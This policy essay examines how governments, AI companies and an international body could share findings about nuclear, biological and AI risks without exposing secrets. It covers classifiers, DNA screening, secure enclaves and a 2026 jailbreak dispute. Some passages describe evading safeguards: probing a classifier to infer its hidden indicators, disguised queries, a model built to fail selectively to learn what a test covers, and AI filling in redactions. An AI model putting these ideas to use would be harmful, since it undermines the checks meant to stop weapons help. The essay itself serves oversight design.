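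National security was harder to debate because the relevant programmes were secret. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the United States had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. The government described the work as defensive. Declaring it could have shown an attacker which weaknesses worried the Americans, and could also have led other states to ask whether the bomb broke the convention. Outsiders could not know which concern weighed more in Washington.

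In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks never resumed. They collapsed partly over secrecy, but states also disagreed about trade and about how much inspections could detect. Carnegie and Carson think the solution to secrecy concerns is for a body to earn a reputation for protecting secrets, but a body that does not yet exist has had no chance to earn one.

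### Choosing what others learn

Carnegie and Carson warn that a successful confidentiality system gives states a new power to influence whom the body investigates, because they can choose when to share sensitive information. Nobody else knows what they have withheld. If France gives a tribunal evidence against one Serbian leader, the judges cannot tell whether France is withholding evidence against another.

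The IAEA's experience fits this warning. The United States has supplied it with the most intelligence, and according to *Briefly Noted*, the Agency scrutinised American allies such as Pakistan less than other states such as Iran as a result. The comparison is imperfect because Iran had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Pakistan had not, so the Agency had much wider rights to inspect Iran. But Washington's silence about Pakistan in 1978 is the behaviour that Carnegie and Carson describe. Russia has complained about the Agency's reliance on intelligence for similar reasons.

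Governments may also stay silent about violations to protect the rules. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicising violations can weaken an international order by revealing how common cheating is and making other states feel less safe. Enforcers who understand this publicise violations selectively. Outsiders cannot tell this motive from the less respectable one of shielding a friendly state.

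An international body can analyse each tip fairly and still form a distorted overall view, because it may receive plenty of evidence about some cases and almost none about others. Carnegie and Carson note that it can protect its reputation by rejecting weak evidence and publishing its procedures, though neither step would supply the missing evidence.

A combined body would have even fewer sources of information on AI, because a few companies hold most of the evidence about the most capable models. Governments can also restrict access. In September 2026, a single request from the White House kept British testers from getting access to a new American model. If the body received information about Chinese models from the US government but none about American models, its reports could be accurate but would cover only half the problem.

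## Ways to share a finding without sharing the secret

The IAEA and the OPCW receive secret information and must then protect it. States and firms have also looked for ways to share a finding without handing over the evidence, so that the recipient has no secret to leak. Some of these methods rely on editors and trusted officials, others on software or physics.

| Method | How far it has got | What the recipient gets | What the recipient can check |
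|---|---|---|---|
| Tear line | Routine use | A judgement without its source | Whether it fits other reports |
| One-day clearance | Occasional use | A judgement and some evidence, in person | Only what the briefers show |
| Exception for a foreign government | Occasional use | A look at the evidence | What its own observers see |
| Coordinated capability reporting | Proposed, though parts exist | A judgement with test results | The results, if it can test the model |
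| Nuclear-query classifier | Deployed by Anthropic in 2025 | A label, harmful or benign | The label, but not the secret reasons behind it |
| Encrypted DNA screening | In use by manufacturers | A match or no match | The matches, but not what the list omits |
| Zero-knowledge warhead comparison | Demonstrated on metal cubes | Same or different | Whether two objects match |
| Test in sealed hardware | Demonstrated with stand-ins | A score | Which programs ran |

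### Tear lines in practice

Once a secret report is finished, the writer drafts a second version below a tear line, leaving out the source and anything that might identify it. The agency that supplied the information approves this version. When reports were on paper, an officer could tear the page at the line and hand over the lower part.

Suppose an informant saw two members of a group unload a fermenter (a tank for growing microbes) at a farm last Tuesday. The text below the line might be: "A group in the region is probably trying to grow a pathogen. We have moderate confidence in this." A health ministry could then check its stock of antibiotics. The group would find it hard to identify the informant from this text because it doesn't mention the date, the farm or the fermenter.

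The 9/11 Commission recommended in 2004 that agencies write the most shareable version of a report first and let readers ask for more detail. A 2012 directive tells American intelligence agencies to put the substance of a report in a tear line, a section written for wider release, at a lower classification level where possible.

Editing an assessment to hide its sources can also change its judgements. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies published an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons alongside a classified estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the public paper had dropped caveats such as "we judge", which made the claims sound firmer. The paper said that some specialists doubted whether Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, but not that the doubters included the Energy Department, which employs the government's centrifuge experts. Naming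 the department would have told readers a lot about how seriously to take the doubt, without exposing any informant.

Hiding the source also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a reader thinks a plot is 50% likely, then receives two reports, each four times as likely to appear if the plot is real as if it is not. If the reports come from separate informants, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If both come from the same informant, the second adds nothing and the probability is 80%. A reader who sees only the text below the line cannot tell which figure is right. The suppliers could solve this by giving a trusted official the informants' identities, or enough information to compare them, but agencies guard that information most closely.

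AI may weaken tear lines further. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, report that experts worry advanced models could help an attacker "fill in" redactions in public documents about nuclear facilities. A model might do this by comparing the document with others on the same facility, or with papers on another plant of the same design. An editor who checks only whether each sentence reveals the secret by itself would miss this risk.

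### One-day clearances

Company staff sometimes need to hear the evidence itself. In 2013 an FBI official disclosed that the bureau had given one-day clearances to dozens of American bank executives after attackers flooded their banks' websites with traffic. The executives went to FBI offices around the country and joined a secret video briefing on who was responsible. Hersman's one-time read-ons would work much the same way. Unlike readers of a tear line, people at a briefing can ask questions.

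A briefing is hard to act on, though. Suppose officials tell an AI company's head of safety that one of the model's answers would help a bomb maker get past a particular obstacle. The engineers need to know which answer to block, but the head of safety isn't allowed to tell them. The company also has to trust the officials, because nobody else at the company can examine the evidence.

A one-day clearance would not normally cover weapon design, because the Atomic Energy Act requires a background investigation before anyone sees Restricted Data. Such a clearance is better suited to sharing news about an attacker than technical detail. For example, an executive who is told to expect a group to try again in March can act on that without explaining why.

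### Showing secrets to foreign officials

An American who gives classified information to a foreign government may be committing espionage, but the US government can authorise the disclosure, even to countries that are not allies. *Sharing Classified Info with Foreign Governments* (Aftergood, 2017) describes how the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency did this with Russia. An agency needs explicit authorisation, such as an exception from the National Disclosure Policy Committee, and an information-sharing agreement with the recipient.

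Between 2007 and 2011 the agency asked for three exceptions, each for a missile defence test. The committee granted them for oral and visual disclosure only, under controlled conditions, so Russian observers could watch and listen but could not be given documents under the exceptions. They attended tests in 2007 and 2010. The agency did not invite them to the third test, in August 2011, and disclosed nothing.

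An observer at a missile test gets better evidence than the reader of a summary, because the observer may see for themselves whether the interceptor misses. The host still chooses which test to show and what equipment to leave uncovered, but it cannot take back anything the observer learns.

The Russian case is mildly encouraging for a combined body because it shows that the United States will sometimes share secrets with a potential enemy when it sees an advantage. But the committee approved one country and one event at a time, which would be slow for a body with many members and frequent reports. A 1992 Defense Department directive applies the same policy to international organisations. Officials must expect the recipient to protect the information about as well as the United States does, and the benefit to the United States must at least equal the value of what it discloses. A secretariat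 might meet the second condition more easily than the first. Restricted Data can be shared only under one of the formal agreements that the Atomic Energy Act allows.

### Reporting dangerous AI capabilities

In the methods described so far, a government holds the secret. With AI, a company is more likely to make the discovery, and the government is more likely to need the information. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reporting system for this situation, based on the software security practice that Microsoft later followed in the Paraphrase Project.

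A "finder" discovers that a model can do something dangerous. The finder may be the company's own test team, an outside evaluator, a government tester or an independent researcher. The finder reports to a "coordinator", ideally an office in the US government, which sorts the reports by seriousness and passes the important ones to "defenders". Defenders could be agencies that protect power grids, other AI companies, or manufacturers of synthetic DNA. The aim is to give them as much time as possible before the public learns of the capability.

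O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented case. Partway through training, a company finds that its model has become much better at breaking into the computers that run critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA repeats the evaluation, is alarmed, and informs the National Security Council. The company tightens security around the model, and federal agencies then use the model to find and repair weaknesses. When an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

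The cryptography findings of December 2026 followed much of this pattern, except that nobody can know whether the defenders' head start will last a year.

This method conveys a judgement together with test results, and a defender with access to the model can repeat the tests. It fails if the finder says nothing. O'Brien and colleagues found several disincentives to telling the government. Many of the experts they interviewed also thought the existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Under a vague rule, a company worried about liability may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while another may report nothing because it doubts that the law would protect its report. Giving more outside researchers access also adds risk, since each extra finder could publish the finding.

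Parts of the system already exist. In late 2024 the government set up the TRAINS Taskforce, whose member agencies would conduct joint risk assessments and attack exercises, according to the Department of Energy. Companies also share information with the government voluntarily. teiss' *Factbox* notes that Anthropic gave CAISI access to unreleased models, with detailed documentation on known vulnerabilities and safety mechanisms. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required companies to report some test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

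The proposal is for one country, which would limit a combined body. If the coordinator is an American office, defenders in Kenya or Brazil hear only what that office decides to pass on. The system also works best while only one company has a capability. In the second hypothetical case, anyone can download an improved biological design tool, and O'Brien and colleagues expect governments to follow progress and develop countermeasures gradually.

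### The nuclear-query classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) leads the US government's testing of advanced AI models for nuclear and radiological risk. According to Axios, Anthropic believed that the agency's tests of Claude were the first use of such a model in a top secret environment. The officials who ran the tests knew which conversations were worrying. Anthropic needed that knowledge in a program that its uncleared engineers could build, which a briefing could not provide.

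After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a shareable list of indicators that separate possible weapons work from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's staff used the list to build the classifier. To check it without showing the government any users' conversations, they took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some harmful and some benign (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). After each check by the NNSA, Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the test.

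Anthropic's fuller figures are more informative than its headline accuracy of 96%:

- the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts;
- it raised no false alarms on the benign ones; and
- it labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

Readers can also use these figures to estimate the number of benign prompts. The only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed, and they made up 3.8% of all prompts. If *h* is the harmful share, then 0.052 × *h* = 0.038, so *h* is about 73%. The other 27%, or about 80 of the 300 prompts, were benign.

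The classifier raised no false alarms on 80 benign prompts, but that sample is too small to show that it never does. If the true false-alarm rate were *f*, the chance of no false alarms in 80 benign prompts would be (1 − *f*)⁸⁰, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3.7%. The test therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7% on similar benign conversations.

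In a million such conversations, a rate of 3.7% would mean 37,000 false alarms. If another 100 conversations came from people trying to build a weapon, the classifier would catch about 95 of them, and a reviewer would have to open about 390 flagged conversations to find each one. The true rate may be far lower, and most people who use Claude are not discussing nuclear physics, so they are much less likely to trigger the classifier. But to show that the rate is below one in a thousand, Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 benign prompts without a false alarm.

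The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a percentage of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red team, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts without knowing that it was running. Anthropic found real conversations more complex and surprising than the test prompts. It concluded that the classifier worked well on them, but gave no error rates.

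The detection rate has a similar weakness. In Anthropic's test, 5.2% of the harmful prompts got past the classifier, and a determined user can try many times. If the attempts were independent, two in a row would succeed only about 0.3% of the time, but a disguise that works once will probably work again. The test prompts were also based on the NNSA's examples, and a real bomb maker might ask in ways the agency had not imagined.

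Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic can check the whole system, because the NNSA does not see users' conversations and Anthropic does not know the secrets behind the list of indicators. If officials left out an indicator because it was too revealing, the classifier may miss the subject they worry about most. Anthropic could not detect the gap, and the NNSA might be unable to explain it. If Anthropic let users see when the classifier reacted, an outsider could also work out part of the list by sending many slightly different questions and noting which ones Claude's safeguards blocked.

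Even so, this is the best working example of turning a secret into something uncleared people can use. The classifier gives only a yes or no about a conversation and does not assess the threat, but engineers can act on its output thousands of times a day.

### Have other companies adopted it?

Anthropic offered its approach to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI models, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The software may be easy to implement, but a company that wanted its own version checked would still need the NNSA's time and trust.

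The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 *Research Update* mentioned classifiers as one possible safeguard and linked to Anthropic's work, but named no company that had copied that work. It also listed the lack of access to classified information as a barrier for AI companies. OpenAI had run into that barrier in 2024, when it tested its o1 model on nuclear questions without any classified information or Restricted Data. The company acknowledged that this limited its ability to assess some steps in building a weapon. It judged that the model could not meaningfully help, but said a comprehensive evaluation would need the Energy Department.

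Anthropic's partnership with the NNSA became uncertain in February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it refused to drop limits on military use of Claude. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. The dispute over military contracts put the classifier at risk, although neither side had objected to it. An installed classifier would keep running without the NNSA, but it would go out of date if nobody with access to the secrets revised the indicators.

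### Choosing a question that needs fewer secrets

Experts can sometimes avoid secret information by asking about a different step in an attack. In 2025 the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation and the Frontier Model Forum brought together AI developers and nuclear security specialists. Lackner and Kara explain that the group asked whether a model could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear facility. It did not ask whether a model could design a bomb, which only people with weapons data could judge. The question about theft and sabotage is arguably more important, since a terrorist group's main obstacle is getting the material.

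The group divided an attack into choosing a target, planning, and carrying out the plan. They agreed that AI would probably help most with the first two, because a model can sift through licensing documents, environmental studies and court records that few people would have the patience to read. Some experts questioned how much of this was new, since older software could also search large amounts of data.

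The result is a judgement with reasons that any reader can check against public sources. The method works less well when assessors need sensitive details. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that much of the important information about guards, weak points and likely attacks on nuclear facilities is sensitive or classified, and that companies struggle to design good tests without it. It hopes to develop tests that need no classified information. Those tests could measure how well a model finds gaps in a fictional plant's defences, but operators would have to judge whether their own plants had the same gaps.

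### Encrypted DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order have two sets of secrets to protect when they screen for dangerous sequences. A drug company doesn't want an outsider to read its order, and a biologist who has identified a new hazard doesn't want to publish it in a list attackers could read. SecureDNA, a free screening system run by a Swiss foundation, checks orders against a list of hazards while keeping both hidden.

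The manufacturer's software cuts an order into overlapping fragments as short as 30 DNA letters and disguises each one. As a simplified example, suppose a fragment is the number 5. The manufacturer multiplies it by a random number, 7, and sends 35 to the key servers. They multiply this by their secret key, 3, and return 105. The manufacturer divides by 7, gets 15, and sends that to the hazard database, whose entries the operators have also multiplied by 3. If 15 is in the database, the order contains a hazard.

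The key servers never receive the 5, and the database never receives an undisguised fragment. With ordinary arithmetic the manufacturer could divide 15 by 5 and find the key, so the real system uses a kind of arithmetic in which nobody knows a practical way to do that division. Several servers each hold a share of the key, and a thief who broke into one could not use its share alone. The key has to be protected because the genomes of known viruses are public, so a thief with both the key and the database could run every known virus through the same steps and see which ones matched.

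The developers tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA ordered from manufacturers in the United States, Europe and China, and manufacturers now use it to screen real orders. An expert can add a hazard for all of them to screen against without telling any of them what it is. The system is therefore one of the few ways to use a dangerous biological finding without publishing it.

The manufacturer learns that an order matches and can ask the customer about it, but the match does not show how dangerous the sequence is or whether the customer means harm. The manufacturer also cannot check what the list leaves out. Someone could order a known virus piece by piece to learn whether it is listed, so the operators have to limit and monitor queries. Encryption does not improve the matching, so if an AI tool redesigns a toxin so that it no longer resembles anything on the list, the encrypted system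 can miss it, as other screening software did in the Paraphrase Project.

### Comparing warheads without seeing them

Arms control inspectors have a similar problem with nuclear warheads. A state that promises to dismantle 100 warheads must convince inspectors that the warheads are real without revealing the design. Since 2007, Britain and Norway have worked on one solution, an "information barrier". This sealed instrument measures an object's radiation and shows only a green or red light. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so in a 2009 exercise the two countries swapped roles and used a radioactive cobalt source in place of a warhead. The weakness is that both sides have to trust the instrument. The host worries that it secretly stores the measurements, and the inspector worries that somebody has rigged it to show green.

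In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret measurement. They took the idea from zero-knowledge proofs, a branch of cryptography in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The inspector needs one warhead, called the template, that both sides accept as genuine. The host fires neutrons through each object at a grid of detectors, which record them as tiny bubbles. Suppose the template would produce 300 bubbles in one detector. The host secretly loads that detector with 700 beforehand, so a real warhead brings the total to 1,000. The host loads each of the other detectors with the number needed to reach the same total, so a genuine warhead produces about 1,000 bubbles everywhere and the inspector learns nothing about its shape. If a fake lets through enough neutrons to make 500 bubbles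 in the first detector, the total there is 1,200. Random variation in such a count is about √1,000, or 32, so a difference of 200 is very unlikely to be chance.

The host could cheat by loading the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets, and the inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind the template and which goes behind the object under test. A set loaded for the fake has a 50% chance of ending up behind the template, where it gives the wrong total. After five rounds, a cheating host has a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection.

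A Princeton-led team demonstrated the principle in 2016 on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, but nobody has publicly reported using it to verify a treaty. The method would fail if the template were a fake, because identical fakes would then pass. Inspectors could reduce this risk by picking a warhead at random from missiles on duty to serve as the template, but they would then have to watch it constantly. If an object doesn't match the template, the image reveals something about how the two differ, so an honest host might give away part of a real warhead's design by positioning it slightly crooked.

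Of all these methods, this one lets the recipient check the most while learning the least, but it can answer only one very narrow question, whether two objects are the same. A combined body could not use it to find out whether a device built from a terrorist group's sketch would explode, because the body has no template to compare with the sketch and the answer depends on physics that somebody has to explain.

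### Tests in sealed computers

Sometimes an AI company won't hand over its model weights and a government won't reveal its test questions. At present, one of them usually gives way. Claude's nuclear tests took place in the government's secure environment, and NNSA (2025) announced that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos, for research rather than risk testing. A company may accept this arrangement from its own government, but it is much less likely to accept it from an international body or from a foreign government that backs one of its competitors.

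A sealed computing environment, often called a secure enclave, would let both keep their secrets. It works as follows:

1. Both parties inspect and approve the program that will run the test.
2. The processor produces a signed certificate of exactly what it has loaded.
3. The company sends its model and the government sends its questions, both encrypted so that only that processor can read them.
4. The program runs the test inside the processor, releases the score and erases the rest.

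The non-profit OpenMined has demonstrated such a test with Anthropic and Britain's AI institute, using a public model and public questions in place of secret ones. Running a very large model this way across many processors is harder, and the parties would need strong evidence that no copy of the weights remained.

The score itself can leak information about the test. A total out of 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries less than seven bits, while a list of right and wrong answers could carry 100. A company could submit a model built to fail whenever a question mentions a particular material, and learn from the score whether the test covers it. Limiting the number of runs would help, as would proof that the model under test is the one the company sells.

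The hardware can also be compromised. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from the protected parts of recent Intel and AMD processors. An attacker could use those keys to forge certificates. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so the parties would have to agree on whose building to keep it in and who guards it. For the most valuable weights or the most sensitive questions, they might need guards from both sides.

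A certificate proves which programs ran, but not that the questions were good. A tester could write easy questions to make a foreign model look dangerous, and the company could not object because it could not see them. The parties could have an expert they both trust read the questions beforehand, but the machine was supposed to make such a person unnecessary. Someone also has to interpret the result, because a health minister cannot tell from a score of 62 out of 100 whether a team of five could now grow a virus. Grading long answers to secret questions may also require a specialist with a security clearance.

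Nuclear test questions also raise a legal difficulty, because they remain Restricted Data even inside an encrypted processor. The Energy Department would have to approve the machine before anyone loaded the questions, and decide whether the score could be released.

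## Three designs for a combined body

A combined body could handle secrets in one of three ways. It could keep everything in one secure store, with analysts who all have the same clearance. It could have separate nuclear, biological and AI divisions that each keep their own files, while a small joint board writes the overall assessment. Or it could be a hub that holds no secrets and only sends questions to governments, laboratories and companies and collects their answers.

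*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes AI institutions that resemble the store and the hub. In the allied partnership, the United States, its allies and companies would jointly train the most advanced models at heavily guarded sites, so one custodian would hold the weights. The International AI Agency would grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes, which already test models themselves.

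### The same question in each design

Suppose an American company is about to release a model, and the body wants to know whether the model could help a small group build a nuclear or biological weapon if its safeguards were removed. Four parties hold the evidence. American weapons laboratories have tested the model on bomb design. A Dutch laboratory has a protocol showing which steps beginners get wrong. The company has records of what the model does with its safeguards off, and British intelligence has an informant's report on a team of five.

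| | Secure store | Divisions and board | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the suppliers send | All their evidence | Evidence to the matching division; the informant's report to the board | Answers only |
| Who reads the evidence | Any analyst who needs it | Each division's staff; the board reads their conclusions | Only the supplier |
| Who can block release | Any supplier | Any supplier, for its own part | Any supplier, by refusing to answer |
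| What states receive | The full report for cleared delegates; a tear line version for the others | The joint assessment, and full chapters where an agreement allows | The same answers for every state |
| What firms receive | The tear line version | The joint assessment; the AI chapter for the model's developer | The answers; further detail for the model's developer |

The store has the most trouble with American law, which provides no way to send Restricted Data to a worldwide secretariat. Unless Congress added one, the store's nuclear section would hold only declassified science and whatever other countries chose to send. The common clearance is also a problem. NATO has something close to it, because each member vets its own citizens and the others accept the result. That works among allies, but the United States would be very unlikely to let Russian officials decide which Russians may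 read about American warheads.

If suppliers to the store kept originator control, any of the four could block the report. Members could instead agree when they join to let the director decide, but suppliers would then probably send much less.

If the body had separate divisions, the nuclear division would in practice consist of officials on loan from the United States and Britain, working in their own governments' buildings. The biological and AI divisions could recruit more widely. The board would combine the divisions' conclusions with the informant's report and might notice something that no single division could. For example, if the model mainly helps people grow a virus in quantity, that ability matters much more once the board knows that the team of five has just bought a fermenter. But the board would have to take the nuclear conclusion on trust unless all its members came from countries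 entitled to see the evidence.

The hub looks simplest, and it may be the only lawful choice for the nuclear part. Its staff would ask the US Energy Department whether the model gives significant help with bomb design, and the department would answer yes or no and state its confidence. The department might also refuse to answer, since Anthropic did not disclose even the overall conclusion of the government's first nuclear tests of Claude.

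The biological part is harder to split up. The Dutch laboratory cannot estimate how many months the model would save without seeing the model's answers, which only the company has. The hub would have to get the laboratory's specialist into the company or arrange a test on a sealed computer. A hub that only forwarded messages would miss any danger that becomes apparent only when two holders' files are combined.

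### What an intruder could take

Suppose the body holds 300 secret files, 100 for each hazard, and an intruder has a 2% chance each year of breaking into any one system and copying everything in it. A single store would lose an average of 0.02 × 300 = 6 files a year. Three divisions with separate systems would also lose an average of 3 × 0.02 × 100 = 6 files a year, but they would have break-ins in about 6% of years instead of 2%.

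Separate systems make it much less likely that an intruder will take everything. If break-ins are independent, the chance of losing all 300 files in one year falls from 2% to 0.02³, or 8 in a million. Divisions are therefore safer if 300 stolen files would do more than three times the harm of 100, which is probably true because a thief could combine them. But three small offices may be easier to break into than one large one. If each had a 3% chance of a break-in, the average loss would rise from six files a year to nine.

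A hub adds no new copy of the evidence, but an intruder would still find the answers there. A list of models that give real help with a weapon would help a thief choose which one to steal. The originals also stay with holders who may guard them badly. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, so none could reliably stop criminal gangs or its own insiders, let alone a state. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

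### Speed and checking

In an emergency, the store's analysts could start work at once because they would already have the files. They might still have to wait for permission from all four suppliers before telling anyone, unless the suppliers had consented in advance. Advance consent would help the hub much less, because its suppliers also have to work out their answers, and a laboratory may need weeks to run a test.

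Answers are also easiest to check with the store. The IAEA examined the Niger documents and exposed them as forgeries, which a hub could not have done.

A hub could put the same question to two holders and compare their answers. The OPCW similarly sends each chemical sample to at least two laboratories, along with control samples whose contents it already knows, and the laboratories must keep passing proficiency tests. A hub could also include questions to which it already had the answer. This would catch a careless holder but probably not a dishonest one, because a government asked about a model will know whether one of its own companies made it, whereas a chemist can't tell from the bottle which country a sample came from.

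A mixed design therefore looks more workable than any of the three alone. It would have a hub for nuclear questions and divisions for biology and AI, where the owners of the information are free to share it. The most detailed plan of this kind covers only one country, and it came out of a dispute in which a company and a government had nowhere to compare their evidence.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

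On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and told the company. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe how the matter then reached the government almost by accident. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before letting any foreign national use either model. The order covered foreigners inside the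 United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

The two sides give different accounts. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that officials told Politico they had spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. One called the export controls a "last resort". An official also told Politico that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the weaknesses.

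Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company had seen a demonstration in which the jailbreak uncovered a few minor software flaws that were already public. It said other available models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier warning and set a 90-minute deadline.

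A day of calls could have ended in a 90-minute deadline, but such calls would be inconsistent with the claim that there was no warning. The technical claims are easier to reconcile, because the NSA could have confirmed that the jailbreak worked and Anthropic could still have been right that it gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic later reported that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Government testers could have run the same comparison before the order went out.

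The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China. Herrera and Nolan also cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

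Officials let some American organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic added that government testers had found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the testers said that about the old safeguards, the order is harder to justify, but their opinion is reported here only by the company.

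The government restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well as Fable that summer, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*.

### The AI Threat Fusion Center

Hersman calls the June dispute a "pickup game", in which the government and the company improvised the rules and had no shared facts. In July 2026 she proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center as a permanent place to share them. Cleared staff from government and industry would work there with classified computers, test models against real intelligence, and judge which dual-use data is too dangerous to publish. She would begin with biological risks, because existing arrangements already cover many cyber risks.

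The center would pass secrets in both directions between the intelligence agencies and the companies. Suppose the agencies know that a group is stuck on one step of growing a pathogen. The center could tell a company's cleared staff to look out for questions about that step, and the company might find a cluster of accounts asking about it in similar words. Without the exchange, the company would have had no reason to think the question unusual, and the agencies wouldn't have known about the accounts.

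Hersman would have companies report suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts and outputs, findings about what a model can do, and signs that foreign spies are targeting them. Companies would keep proprietary information and any user logs that identify people. This protects privacy, but the center wouldn't know who was behind a suspicious pattern, so agencies that wanted to find the user would need a court order or some other legal route.

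Companies would also get legal protection:

- **Firewalls** would stop the government from using shared threat data for punitive regulation or law enforcement.
- **Safe harbours** would reduce the liability of companies that share in good faith, including under export control law. Hersman's model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.
- **Antitrust safeguards** would answer the worry that rivals who pool information are colluding. The center would combine anonymised data itself, so that companies never exchanged it with each other. US competition authorities accepted in 2014 that well-designed sharing need not break the law.

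The firewall needs more work. Read literally, it could stop the police from using a company's report to arrest someone who was making a pathogen, which can't be the intention. It is also unclear whether the June order would have counted as punitive. Officials saw it as protecting the country, while Anthropic lost its two best models for more than two weeks. A workable rule might bar the government from fining a company over what it reports, but still let the government block a dangerous model after independently testing the claim.

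Hersman's model for oversight is the National Counterterrorism Center, which analyses intelligence that other agencies collect. Her proposed center would do no spying or policing of its own, and companies would help govern it. Had it existed in June, it might have let Anthropic's cleared staff see what the NSA had verified, but it could not have stopped Jassy from raising the jailbreak on a phone call.

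In her American plan, Hersman prefers to link national bodies, starting with the American and British testing institutes, because she thinks a fully joint international entity would be "too complex and slow to negotiate". The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, could join later if its members can manage the export controls. So she wants something like the secure store inside the United States and something like the hub between allies. In September the White House asked American companies to keep new models from British testers, which suggests that even the link to Britain would be fragile.

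The administration has at least endorsed the general idea of cooperation. In October the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, urged deeper collaboration with industry and warned against overregulation (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

### Objections to all three designs

States without clearances would get only summaries. In the 17-party example, only one party could read the whole report. The June order showed how much countries resent depending on decisions they had no part in. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complaining that a foreign government had switched off a model British hospitals were piloting.

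A summary is more than most of these countries get now, and a hub would at least give them all the same one. They could also help decide which questions the body asks. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the IAEA's board reserves 13 of its 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology and that the members elect the other 22. A similar board could let Kenya vote on whether to investigate an AI model even if no Kenyan could read the file on it.

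British and Canadian courts have another partial answer, which is to have a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate read and challenge secret evidence on behalf of the person it is used against, who can't see it. A state could likewise choose a cleared expert from another country to read an assessment for it. But special advocates usually can't discuss the evidence with the person they represent once they have read it.

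Rival firms may not trust a single custodian either. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* warns that companies may stay silent about a danger for fear of leaking trade secrets or attracting liability. The June events will not have reassured them, since a partner's bug report led within days to the loss of a product. Separate analysts for each firm would help, as would a promise of compensation for leaks, which the OPCW doesn't offer. With a hub, firms keep their files but still answer questions about themselves. Outside evaluators who already work inside the companies could answer some of those questions instead.

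The hardest objection to meet is that the public cannot correct secret assessments. After the June order, nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government for an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good. They could argue this because security professionals use rival models every day and can see what they do. Outsiders have no comparable experience of bomb design, so a mistaken nuclear assessment could go uncorrected for years.

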